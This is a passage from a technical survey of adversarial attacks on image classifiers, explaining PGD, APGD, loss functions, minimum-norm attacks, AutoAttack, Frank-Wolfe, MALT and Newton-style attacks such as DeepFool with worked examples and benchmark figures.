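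The perturbation in this theorem points along the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1, rather than along a gradient, so an attacker could compute it from the data without looking at the network. The result holds for any width and any starting weights. Its main restriction is that the training set must be smaller than the input dimension, or at least that few examples lie exactly at the margin. In experiments, however, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation changed almost all labels in much larger sets too.

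*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple explanation of why a small change to an image can be enough. Its data form k clusters, whose centres have length √d and are at right angles to one another, and each of the two classes contains several clusters. The paper proves that gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network gives each hidden neuron a weight vector close to an average of cluster centres. Suppose an image lies at the centre of the first cluster. If a neuron's weight vector is that centre alone, its weighted sum is d and the vector's length is √d, so an attacker has to move the image a distance of √d to bring the sum to zero. If the weight vector is the sum of all k centres, the weighted sum is still d, but the vector's length is √(kd), so a distance of √(d/k) is enough. With ten clusters and d = 3,072, the distance drops from 55 to 18.

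Li and colleagues propose training the network to identify the individual cluster instead of only the class. They prove that such a network learns the centres separately and regains a robust distance proportional to √d. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, finer labels also improved robustness. In this setting, then, the network is fragile because coarse labels let gradient descent average the centres, not because the data or the architecture make fragility unavoidable.

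None of these results covers a deep network trained on photographs in the usual way, and the only ones that cover adversarial training are limited to the lazy regime. Networks trained against FGSM often resist it but remain vulnerable to attacks with more steps. Bubeck and colleagues describe explaining this theoretically as an open challenge.

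## Multi-step gradient attacks, and what each extra step buys

An FGSM attacker computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it for the whole perturbation. If the gradient changes along the way, some pixel values move in the wrong direction. A multi-step attacker moves a short distance, then recomputes the gradient and adjusts the direction. Each extra step requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

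In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio proposed repeating small FGSM steps. The version of PGD that Mądry and colleagues made standard is nearly the same method, but it starts from a random point.

### PGD line by line

For an L-infinity budget, PGD consists of a start followed by k rounds of stepping and projecting:

- Start: draw every value of δ₀ at random between −ε and ε.
- Step: compute u = δₜ + α · sign(g(x + δₜ)), where α is the step size and g is the gradient at the current image.
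- Projection: obtain δₜ₊₁ by clipping every value of u to the range from −ε to ε, and the resulting image to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 out of 255, the budget is eight levels and the step size is two. The random start puts the value at 105. If the slope is positive three times in a row, the value moves to 107, then to 108 (clipped from 109), and stays at 108 on the third step. If the slope then turns negative because the other pixels have changed, the value drops to 106. FGSM takes only one step, so it would have moved the value from 100 to 108 or 92 without correcting it later.

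Taking the sign of the gradient keeps the step the same length however small the gradient is. Near a correctly classified image the gradient is often very small, so a step proportional to it would hardly move the image. With an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε.

The step size must be large enough for k steps to cross the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of two levels each, a total of 14 levels for a budget of eight. A pixel value that starts on the wrong side can therefore still reach the other.

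### What more steps and restarts add

Mądry and colleagues attacked that network, which classifies 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, with one, seven and twenty gradients.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Robust accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 56.1% | 35.7% |
| PGD | 7 | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| PGD | 20 | 45.8% | 47.5% |

The single step achieves three quarters of the success rate of the twenty-step attack. The next six steps lower robust accuracy by about one percentage point each, and the following thirteen by about a third of a point each. AutoAttack, which uses up to 9,727 passes per image compared with 40 for twenty PGD steps, left robust accuracy at 44.04% on a very similar network from the same group. The gains from extra steps can level off even earlier. For a CIFAR-10 network in *MemLoss* (2025), PGD left 52.23% of images correctly classified after 40 steps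 and 52.13% after 200.

Random restarts are another way to use extra gradients. If one run has a 10% chance of fooling the network on an image, twenty independent runs have an 88% chance of at least one success. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, at ε = 0.3, FGSM left 95.6% of the digits correctly classified. One run of 40 PGD steps left 93.2%, one run of 100 left 91.8%, and twenty runs of 40 left 90.4%. Twenty runs of 100 steps, or 2,000 gradients per image, still left 89.3%.

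To find out why restarts help so little, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, with perturbations nearly at right angles to one another, yet the final losses were almost equal, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone will find much higher losses than PGD. The conjecture is only about how high the loss can go, so an attacker might still do better by maximising something else, and much of the later progress came from doing that.

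### APGD's step size and momentum

A fixed step size is a compromise, because large steps cross the allowed region quickly but overshoot peaks in the loss, while small steps climb the nearest peak and miss higher ones. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations except at the smallest step sizes, which don't give better final results.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the allowed region, and halves it when progress stalls. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and it did not halve the step then. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

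The checks come at fixed fractions of the total iterations, so a run of 1,000 spends the first 220 exploring with the largest step. Its loss therefore rises more slowly than in a run of 100, but ends higher. The attacker has to choose the number of iterations in advance, because stopping a long run early wastes the exploration.

APGD also uses momentum, making each move 75% of the new step plus 25% of the previous move. If the gradient keeps reversing along some direction, successive moves partly cancel there, while movement in consistent directions continues.

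### The choice of loss

Cross-entropy can give the attacker no direction at all. If z is the list of class scores and p the list of probabilities computed from them, the gradient of the loss is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i.

When the network is almost certain of the correct class y, 1 − p_y and the other classes' probabilities pᵢ are all close to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic the gradient can then round to exactly zero, and since the sign of zero is zero, PGD does not move. A defender can cause this without changing any classification by multiplying all the scores by a large constant. This is a simple form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 defence. APGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% of images correctly classified, while APGD with a different loss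 and nine target classes left 41.16%. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the cross-entropy made ordinary PGD far more effective.

Maximising cross-entropy can also favour a failed attack over a successful one. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10 image. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30% and the strongest wrong class 20%, so the attack fails, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 35% and the strongest wrong class 57%, so the attack succeeds, but the loss is only 1.057. On each of three adversarially trained networks, Liu and colleagues found between 173 and 215 images on which PGD failed but another attack succeeded. PGD's failed attempts had a higher average loss than the other attack's successes.

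Carlini and Wagner's margin loss avoids both problems. It is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, so it is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. It still grows when the defender multiplies the scores, and Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle cause problems again. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 4 and 1, the margin is −1 and the DLR loss is −1/4. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand changes the margin to −1,000 but leaves the DLR loss at −1/4.

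Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 defended networks, with 100 iterations and five restarts. These are the average robust accuracies, with the fixed-step version that most often did best in the first row:

| | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered average accuracy by more than four points without any additional gradients, while switching from a fixed to an adaptive step lowered it by one or two points at most. However, a few networks account for much of the effect of changing the loss. On one of them, APGD left 89.48% of images correctly classified with cross-entropy and none with the targeted DLR loss. That network alone contributes roughly two points to the difference between the averages.

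The choice of loss also matters on networks without such obvious masking. Liu and colleagues ran several attacks for 500 steps on a CIFAR-10 network trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training. PGD with cross-entropy left 51.5% of the images correctly classified, and a Carlini–Wagner attack confined to the same budget left 46.3%. Their own attack, SDM, left 45.6%. It first lowers the probability of the correct class, then lowers those of the weaker wrong classes one after another so that the strongest wrong class can overtake the correct one.

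### Minimum-norm attacks

PGD and APGD search within a given budget. The original Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works. In its L2 version, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(z_y − max zᵢ, 0), where max zᵢ is the highest score among the wrong classes.

The second term is positive while the network classifies the input correctly and falls to zero once a wrong class's score reaches that of the correct class. As in the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, the attacker has to search for the best weight c. Each value tried takes a full optimisation, which makes the attack strong but computationally intensive. To keep pixel values valid without clipping, the attacker writes each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises w instead.

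In 2019, Rony and colleagues introduced DDN ("decoupling direction and norm"), which removes the search over c and so replaces the series of Carlini–Wagner optimisations with a single run. At each step, DDN uses the gradient to choose a direction, then rescales the perturbation to a length that it sets separately. The next length is a few per cent shorter if the current image fools the network and a few per cent longer if it doesn't. The image moves back and forth across the boundary between classes while the direction improves, and DDN keeps the shortest perturbation that worked.

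DDN works with L2 distances. FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack (Pintor et al., 2021), extends the idea to other norms, including L-infinity. Until it finds a first adversarial example, FMN estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the margin as linear and dividing the remaining margin by the dual norm of the gradient. For L-infinity, the dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so a margin of 2 and a sum of 50 give an estimated distance of 0.04. After the first success, FMN shrinks or expands the budget in ever smaller proportions, much as DDN does.

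FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, also relies on a local linear model. At each step, its targeted version approximates the boundary between the correct class and one wrong class by a plane, and moves towards that plane while staying close to the original image. On most of the colour-image networks that Croce and Hein tested, it came within a percentage point of targeted APGD, though usually slightly weaker.

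### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

AutoAttack's untargeted APGD run uses cross-entropy, and its targeted runs use a form of the DLR loss. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, a gradient-free random search that changes square patches of the image. Croce and Hein combined these with FAB because the four attacks fail in different situations. In their tests, targeted APGD was at most 12 points behind the best single attack on every network, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some network.

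Square Attack helps most where gradients are useless. One CIFAR-10 defence used a discontinuous activation function, and FAB did not fool it on any image. Targeted APGD left 32.34% of images correctly classified, Square Attack left 20.44%, and all four attacks together left 18.50%. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks. More PGD steps do not help where the gradient points the wrong way, but a search that does not use gradients may.

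### Averaging instead of projecting

A PGD step can leave the allowed region, and the projection then brings it back. The Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, never leaves the region. At each step it finds the point of the region that is best on the current tangent plane and moves part of the way there. For an L-infinity budget, that point is the FGSM perturbation computed from the current gradient, so the update is

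δₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)δₜ + γ · ε · sign(g),

where γ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The perturbation is a weighted average of FGSM perturbations, and an average of points inside a box is also inside the box. With a single step and γ = 1, the method is FGSM.

The factor 1 − γ shrinks the existing perturbation at every step. With γ = 1/4, a pixel value whose slope keeps the same sign has moved 68% of the way to its limit after four steps. PGD with steps of ε/4, starting from the original image, would have reached the limit.

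Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on two undefended networks, using 1,000 MNIST digits with ε = 0.3 and 250 ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05. Their attacks were targeted, each at a random wrong class, and FGSM mostly failed at this harder task:

| | MNIST success rate | MNIST steps | ImageNet success rate | ImageNet steps |
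|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.5% | 1 | 1.2% | 1 |
| PGD | 100% | 6.2 | 100% | 8.7 |
| FGSM steps with momentum | 100% | 4.0 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 100% | 3.3 | 100% | 4.8 |

On an undefended network, a few extra gradient steps can raise the success rate by almost 100 percentage points. The choice of iterative method matters far less. Most of the reduction in steps compared with PGD comes from momentum, which the Frank-Wolfe attack also uses. On ImageNet, momentum alone cuts the mean number of steps from 8.7 to 5.0, and averaging removes only another 0.2. Averaging more clearly helps by making perturbations smaller. The Frank-Wolfe perturbations on ImageNet had a mean L-infinity size of 0.019, compared with 0.049 for PGD.

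Chen and colleagues also prove a convergence rate. They measure progress by the largest gain in loss that a linear approximation predicts within the allowed region. They show that the smallest such gain over T steps has an upper bound proportional to 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The theorem assumes a smooth loss, which ReLU networks do not have, and it guarantees only that the attack approaches a point where the gradient offers no further improvement. The network may still classify that point correctly.

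The case for Frank-Wolfe is stronger under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes. The best L1 step on a tangent plane puts the whole budget on the pixel value with the steepest slope, so each Frank-Wolfe step adds at most one changed value. PGD, by contrast, must project onto an L1 ball, which requires a special algorithm. *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, December 2025) compared several Frank-Wolfe variants with PGD under L1 budgets. On a CIFAR-10 network with 94.37% accuracy and a budget of 64/255, ten Frank-Wolfe steps reduced accuracy to 92.08% by changing an average of 2.8 values per image. Ten PGD steps changed nearly 3,000 values and reduced accuracy only to 94.19%. PGD achieved so little because it spread a total of 64 levels over those values, or about 0.02 levels each.

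The more elaborate variants brought no improvement. Adding momentum left 92.13%, and "away steps", which remove weight from earlier choices that turned out badly, left 92.10%. Korotkova and Katrutsa also report that Frank-Wolfe ran about a hundred times faster than PGD, but avoiding the projection can't be the main reason. In the same tests, FGSM took 154 milliseconds per image and a single Frank-Wolfe step took 1.3, although both need one gradient and neither needs an L1 projection. The difference probably comes from how the code processed the images.

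### Where the steps go

Averages over all images hide a sharp division between the images on which an attack succeeds and those on which it fails. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran PGD on twelve defended networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. They started from the original image and allowed up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. Among the images on which the attack succeeded, the median number of steps needed was three for eleven of the networks and two for the twelfth. The means were between three and eight.

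Three steps of ε/4 can change a pixel value by at most three quarters of its budget. So for at least half of the fooled images, PGD found an adversarial example well inside the allowed region, before it needed to project.

Images that resist the attack take up nearly all the computation. On one ImageNet network, standard PGD took 29.1 million steps to attack the 50,000 test images. Only about 35,000 of these steps, or 0.1%, were on images it fooled. The rest were on resistant images, at 1,000 steps each. The 29.1 million total assumes that the attack stops at its first success on each image. Doldo and colleagues point out that three popular attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) do not check for success during a PGD run, so they take all 1,000 steps on every image.

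Steps late in a run have very little effect. Raising the limit from 500 to 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.09 percentage points on the seven CIFAR networks, and did not change it on four of them.

### Cycles

On many resistant images, PGD ends up cycling through the same points. Suppose the nearest adversarial example lies just outside the allowed region, which is a box, opposite the middle of one face. The gradient points towards that example, so PGD moves to the face and then along it. Because the step has a fixed length, PGD overshoots the best point on the face. The slope along the face then has the opposite sign, so PGD moves back by the same amount, overshoots again, and keeps alternating between the two points. Doldo and colleagues also saw longer cycles, mostly on CIFAR images, and found cycles only on the boundary of the region.

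Once a perturbation repeats, the rest of the run is useless if the attack uses a fixed step size and no momentum, and the network has no randomness. Under these conditions, each perturbation depends only on the previous one. If the perturbation after step 90 equals the one after step 88, step 91 must repeat step 89, and the attack will keep alternating between the same two perturbations. It has already checked both, and neither fooled the network.

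A repeat must also come eventually, because the number of possible perturbations is finite. With steps of ε/4 from the original image, each pixel value can take only nine positions between −ε and ε. Cycles appear within a hundred steps because of the overshooting, since a CIFAR image has 9³⁰⁷² possible perturbations, too many for finiteness alone to explain such early repeats.

To detect repeats cheaply, Doldo and colleagues reduce each perturbation to a short fingerprint and compare it with the earlier ones. Robust accuracy stays exactly the same, since the only steps they skip are ones that could not have changed the result. The savings vary greatly between networks:

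| Networks | Reduction in PGD steps |
|---|---|
| Four of five ImageNet networks | 90–92% |
| The fifth ImageNet network | 42% |
| Two of four CIFAR-100 networks | about 96% |
| The other two CIFAR-100 networks | under 2% |
| Two of three CIFAR-10 networks | 95–96% |
| The third CIFAR-10 network | 46% |

On the two CIFAR-100 networks where the reduction was almost zero, the median resistant image went through all 1,000 steps without a repeat. Runs limited to 100 steps also benefited, with reductions of 20% to 60% in several cases.

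A cycle shows that one run has failed, but an adversarial example may still exist elsewhere in the region. Doldo and colleagues also tried restarting from a random point whenever they detected a cycle, up to 500 steps in total. This lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points on any of the seven CIFAR networks. Cycle detection does not carry over directly to APGD, because APGD's next move also depends on its previous move and current step size. The comparison at equal numbers of passes covers the dispute over whether APGD is worth its added complexity.

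### Choosing better targets

The computation needed to test robustness also depends heavily on the number of target classes. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, but ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, and the easiest one to reach may not be among those nine. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) chooses targets by assuming that the network is nearly linear over the distance from an input to an adversarial example, as Bubeck and colleagues proved for random networks.

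For a linear classifier, the L2 distance from an image to the boundary with class i is exactly

(z_y − zᵢ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zᵢ‖.

The numerator is the correct class's lead over another class, and the denominator is the rate at which the attacker can reduce that lead. Suppose the runner-up trails by 2 points and the attacker can close the gap at 1 point per unit of distance. Another class trails by 5 points, but its gap closes at 4 points per unit. The boundary with the lower-scoring class is closer, at 1.25 units instead of 2.

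MALT computes this distance for the 100 wrong classes with the highest scores and runs targeted APGD on the nine closest. In two of the paper's ImageNet examples, AutoAttack failed but MALT succeeded by targeting classes ranked 18th and 52nd by score. The formula gives L2 distances, but the tests used L-infinity budgets, for which the exact linear distance has the L1 norm in the denominator. Using that norm might improve the attack.

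MALT takes at most 1,900 passes per image: 100 backward passes to rank the classes, and 900 forward and 900 backward passes for the nine attacks. AutoAttack takes up to 9,727. On the same hardware, MALT ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. The speedup was smaller on CIFAR-100 because the networks were easier to fool, so fewer images had to go through all four parts of AutoAttack. Across nine defended networks, robust accuracy under MALT was equal to that under AutoAttack or up to 0.07 points lower, and Melamed and colleagues report that MALT fooled the networks on every image that AutoAttack did.

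MALT is faster because it leaves out Square Attack, which accounts for 5,000 of the passes saved, and FAB, which accounts for 2,727. Targeted APGD with the ordinary choice of classes was already nearly as strong as the full AutoAttack ensemble on such networks, coming within 0.1 points of it in Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget. Better targeting closes that gap and succeeds on a few more images, about three out of 5,000 on the strongest ImageNet network. AutoAttack still needs Square Attack for defences that mask their gradients.

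### Other ways to save passes

Researchers who test many networks often shorten AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, because images that resist the early steps are rarely misclassified later. Its accuracies were about 0.5 percentage points higher than those on RobustBench. This error is small for a rough estimate but larger than the gaps between many attacks in this section. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) instead changes the loss to a margin between class probabilities. PMA+, an ensemble built around this loss, was stronger and faster than AutoAttack.

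An attack can also reduce the computation in each step. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, found that after a few PGD steps, the values inside a network hardly change from one step to the next, especially in adversarially trained networks. Most of each forward pass therefore repeats the previous one. Their attack, Spiking-PGD, uses the fact that a linear layer's new output equals its old output plus the layer applied to the change in its input. If that change is below a chosen threshold, the attack skips the calculation and reuses the old output.

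Reusing an output breaks the chain of derivatives that a backward pass follows, so Hou and colleagues substitute an approximate gradient for the skipped parts. The method therefore saves computation mostly in the forward pass. When they used it to generate images for adversarial training, they produced comparable networks with 30% of the original computation.

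## Newton steps that need only a gradient

PGD takes steps of a fixed size, which the attacker chooses in advance. Newton's method instead calculates the length of each step from the function itself. DeepFool, NewtonFool and Thundernna use Newton's method in a way that needs only a gradient. They can look like second-order attacks because the method is best known in optimisation, where it needs second derivatives.

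### Finding a zero and finding a maximum

Newton's method replaces a function with a simpler approximation at the current point, solves the problem exactly for the approximation, moves to that solution and repeats. To find where a function f of one variable is zero, it uses the tangent line, which crosses zero at

x − f(x)/f′(x).

At a maximum or minimum, the slope is zero. To find one, the method applies the same formula to f′ instead of f, which gives

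x − f′(x)/f″(x).

The function f(x) = x² − 6x + 5 is zero at 1 and 5 and has its minimum at 3. At x = 0 its value is 5, its slope is −6 and its second derivative is 2. From there, the root-finding step goes to 5/6, close to the zero at 1, while the optimisation step goes to 6/2 = 3, the minimum.

For an image with d pixel values, root-finding means solving the single equation f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀδ = 0. With d unknowns, it has infinitely many solutions, which form a plane. The shortest one points along the gradient:

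δ = −f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖².

To optimise a function, Newton's method solves d equations at once, g + Hδ = 0, where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. Root-finding avoids the Hessian because it uses only the function's value and gradient.

An attacker can treat the problem as optimisation, by maximising the loss within a perturbation budget, or as root-finding, by looking for the boundary between the correct class and a wrong one. For root-finding, f is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score, which is zero at the boundary.

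### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the root-finding step repeatedly in a minimum-norm attack. With two classes, the sign of f gives the class. DeepFool computes δ from the formula above, moves the image by δ, and repeats until the sign changes. Because the steps can approach the boundary without crossing it, the attacker finally multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02. Bubeck and colleagues' theorems on random networks use a single step of the same form, but it goes at least ten times as far as the tangent plane requires.

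Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that, with two classes, DeepFool is the normal flow method, which is Newton's method for a system with more unknowns than equations. They add that it can also be seen as gradient descent with an automatically chosen step size. Both descriptions are correct, and neither involves curvature.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong class's boundary using the same formula MALT later used to choose its targets. It steps to the closest boundary, then repeats this from the new point. Each iteration needs the gradient of every class score, unless the attacker considers only the highest-scoring classes.

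For an L-infinity budget, the shortest step to the linearised boundary is

δ = −f(x) · sign(∇f(x))/‖∇f(x)‖₁.

This Newton step is an FGSM step on the correct class's lead, with the step size calculated instead of chosen. If the lead is 2 and its gradient is (3, −1), each coordinate moves by 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5, so δ = (−0.5, 0.5). In the linear approximation, the lead then falls by 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, to exactly zero.

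### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a classifier takes inputs a and b and outputs f = a² + b − 1. The boundary is the curve b = 1 − a², and the gradient is (2a, 1). DeepFool starts from the point (1, 2), where f = 2.

| Step | Point | f | Gradient | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 2 | (2, 1) | (−0.8, −0.4) |
| 2 | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.64 | (0.4, 1) | (−0.221, −0.552) |
| 3 | (−0.021, 1.048) | 0.049 | (−0.041, 1) | (0.002, −0.049) |
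| End | (−0.019, 1.000) | 0.000004 | | |

In the first step, the squared length of the gradient is 2² + 1² = 5, so the move is −2/5 times (2, 1), or (−0.8, −0.4). This would reach the boundary if f were linear, but f bends upwards in a, so its value is still 0.64, the square of the move in a. As the moves get shorter, their squares shrink much faster, and after three steps f is almost exactly zero. Multiplying the total perturbation by 1.02 then brings f to −0.019, which changes the class.

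Newton's method for optimisation can't take a step here because the Hessian's only non-zero entry is the 2 from a², so the matrix has no inverse. The function has a boundary to cross, but it has no maximum or minimum because the second entry of its gradient is always 1.

DeepFool's perturbation in this example is 1.43 long. The closest point on the boundary, (0.313, 0.902), is 1.30 away, so DeepFool overestimates the distance by about 10%. Root-finding leads to a zero near the starting point, but not necessarily to the nearest one. Each step takes the shortest path to the boundary given by the current tangent plane, but several such steps together may not be the shortest path to the real boundary.

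### How close DeepFool gets

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations on undefended networks. They compared its perturbations with those of FGSM, setting FGSM's ε to the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of the images. Sizes are L2 lengths relative to the image:

| Network | DeepFool size | FGSM size | DeepFool time | FGSM time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
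| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 110 ms | 20 ms |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 1,100 ms | 180 ms |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 800 ms | 80 ms |

DeepFool's perturbations were five times smaller on the first two networks and 25 times smaller on GoogLeNet, though DeepFool took six to ten times as long to run. The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations about as small as DeepFool's on the CIFAR-10 network, but took more than 50 seconds per image.

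The comparison exaggerates DeepFool's advantage over FGSM in two ways. First, it measures perturbations in L2, but FGSM changes every pixel value, a strategy suited to an L-infinity budget. When the researchers measured both attacks in L-infinity on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations were only two to three times smaller. Second, FGSM had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool found a separate distance for each image.

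DeepFool's perturbations are often much larger than necessary. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) checked them for two properties of a minimal perturbation. It should end on the boundary, so that any shortening restores the correct class. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations could shrink by roughly a tenth before the success rate dropped sharply. A minimal perturbation should also meet the boundary at a right angle, pointing along the gradient at its end point. In the two-dimensional example, the angle between DeepFool's perturbation and that gradient is 48°. The average cosine of this angle was 0.14 (about 82°) for a ResNet-18 and 0.89 for LeNet, a much simpler network.

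SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool to the boundary, computes the gradient there and projects the perturbation onto that gradient's direction. It then runs DeepFool again from the projected point, and repeats these steps until a projected point fools the network. On an undefended ImageNet network (ResNet-50), this reduced the median L2 perturbation from 0.31 to 0.09, while the average number of gradients rose from 23 to 37. Like DeepFool, the projection uses no second derivatives. It corrects for the boundary's curvature by using the gradient at the boundary point.

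Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also prove that DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary if the gradient changes slowly and never becomes too small, and if the boundary is close enough. ReLU networks do not meet the first condition, and defended networks can be harder to linearise. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, DeepFool failed on 6.6% of the digits, and its median perturbation was 5.31, compared with 1.37 for SuperDeepFool.

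An attacker with a fixed L2 budget can shorten any DeepFool perturbation that exceeds it. *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) scales the whole perturbation by one factor, which preserves its direction. The shortened perturbation usually stops before the decision boundary, so the attack succeeds mainly on images whose original perturbation was within the budget.

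### Which function to set to zero

The root-finding step works for any function whose zero marks the attacker's goal. Longari et al. (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, attack a detector that looks for intrusions in a car's internal network. The detector produces a reconstruction error instead of class scores, so they subtract a threshold θ from the error L and apply DeepFool's formula to the difference:

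δ = −(L − θ)∇L/‖∇L‖².

An attacker could apply the same formula to a classifier's cross-entropy loss, but the approximation can be very poor. For example, if a linear classifier has two classes and the correct class's score leads by 5, the loss is log(1 + exp(−5)), or 0.0067. It initially rises by about 0.0067 for each unit the lead falls. At the decision boundary, the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. By the tangent-line approximation, the attacker would have to reduce the lead by 103, although 5 is enough. Applying the formula to the lead itself gives exactly 5. DeepFool is fast partly because it uses the network's scores, which are much closer to linear than its loss.

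### NewtonFool

NewtonFool, from Jang, Wu and Jha (2017), in *Objective Metrics and Gradient Descent Algorithms for Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, applies the root-finding step to the probability p of the class that the network currently predicts. To reduce p by an amount s on the tangent plane, the shortest move is −s∇p/‖∇p‖². NewtonFool takes s to be the smaller of two values:

s = min(η‖x‖‖∇p‖, p − 1/K),

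where x is the original image, K is the number of classes and η is a setting, 0.01 in the experiments. Once p is below 1/K, some other class must have a higher probability, so there is no reason to aim lower. The other limit keeps each move to at most 1% of the image's length. It matters when the network is confident, because the probability then has almost the same problem as the loss. In the linear example with a lead of 5, the tangent line predicts that the lead must fall by 74 to bring p down to one half.

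Suppose p = 0.9, there are ten classes, the image has length 10 and the gradient has length 2. To reach 1/K = 0.1, p would have to fall by 0.8, but the length limit allows a fall of only 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2. NewtonFool therefore moves the image by 0.2 / 2 = 0.1 and computes a new gradient. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which presents a software library of attacks and defences, describes the method as gradient descent with an adaptive step size.

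Jang and colleagues also explain why they aim for a small positive probability instead of p = 0. A probability can't be negative, so a point where it is zero is a minimum, and the gradient vanishes there. Newton's method converges quickly only to zeros where the slope is not zero.

NewtonFool fooled undefended networks on all 5,000 MNIST digits and all 1,200 traffic signs tested. It reduced the average probability of the original class from 0.93 to 0.40 on MNIST and from 0.90 to 0.25 on the traffic signs. The perfect success rate means little by itself, since the attack had no fixed budget. Its speed is the more useful result. It ran up to 49 times faster than DeepFool, with perturbations of similar quality. NewtonFool needs the gradient of one class probability per iteration, while DeepFool needs one for each class, and the traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes. NewtonFool was only moderately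 slower than FGSM, but FGSM's time included a search over values of ε in steps of 0.001.

### Thundernna's derivation

Ye (2021), in *Thundernna*, proposed a one-step attack that would combine the strength of a second-order method with the computation of a first-order one. Ye starts from Newton's formula for a minimum, x − f′(x)/f″(x), and changes the minus sign to a plus because an attacker wants to increase the loss. The next move is to let f′ be the loss, so that f is the integral of the loss and f″ is the loss's gradient. The step becomes the loss divided by its gradient, which requires no Hessian. Ye then replaces the loss in the numerator with a vector of ones, arguing that a trained network's loss is roughly constant. The perturbation is therefore

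δᵢ = 1/gᵢ for every pixel value i,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to that value.

Ye correctly calls the result a first-order attack, but the claim to second-order strength does not follow from the derivation, for reasons the paper does not discuss. Using Newton's method to minimise the integral of the loss is the same as using it to find a zero of the loss. The gradient of the loss is the second derivative of that integral, but it contains no information about how the loss itself curves. In one dimension, adding L/L′ to the input moves it away from the zero, to the point where the tangent line reaches twice the current loss. For a confident network, twice the loss is still far too little to cause an error. In the linear example above, the step reduces the lead only from 5 to about 4.

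The derivation fails for images with more than one pixel. The gradient of a function f of d variables is a list of d numbers, while the loss is a single number, so the two cannot be equal. If the slope of f in every coordinate had to equal the loss, all the entries of the loss's gradient would have to be equal, because the order of differentiation must not matter. This is not true of an image classifier.

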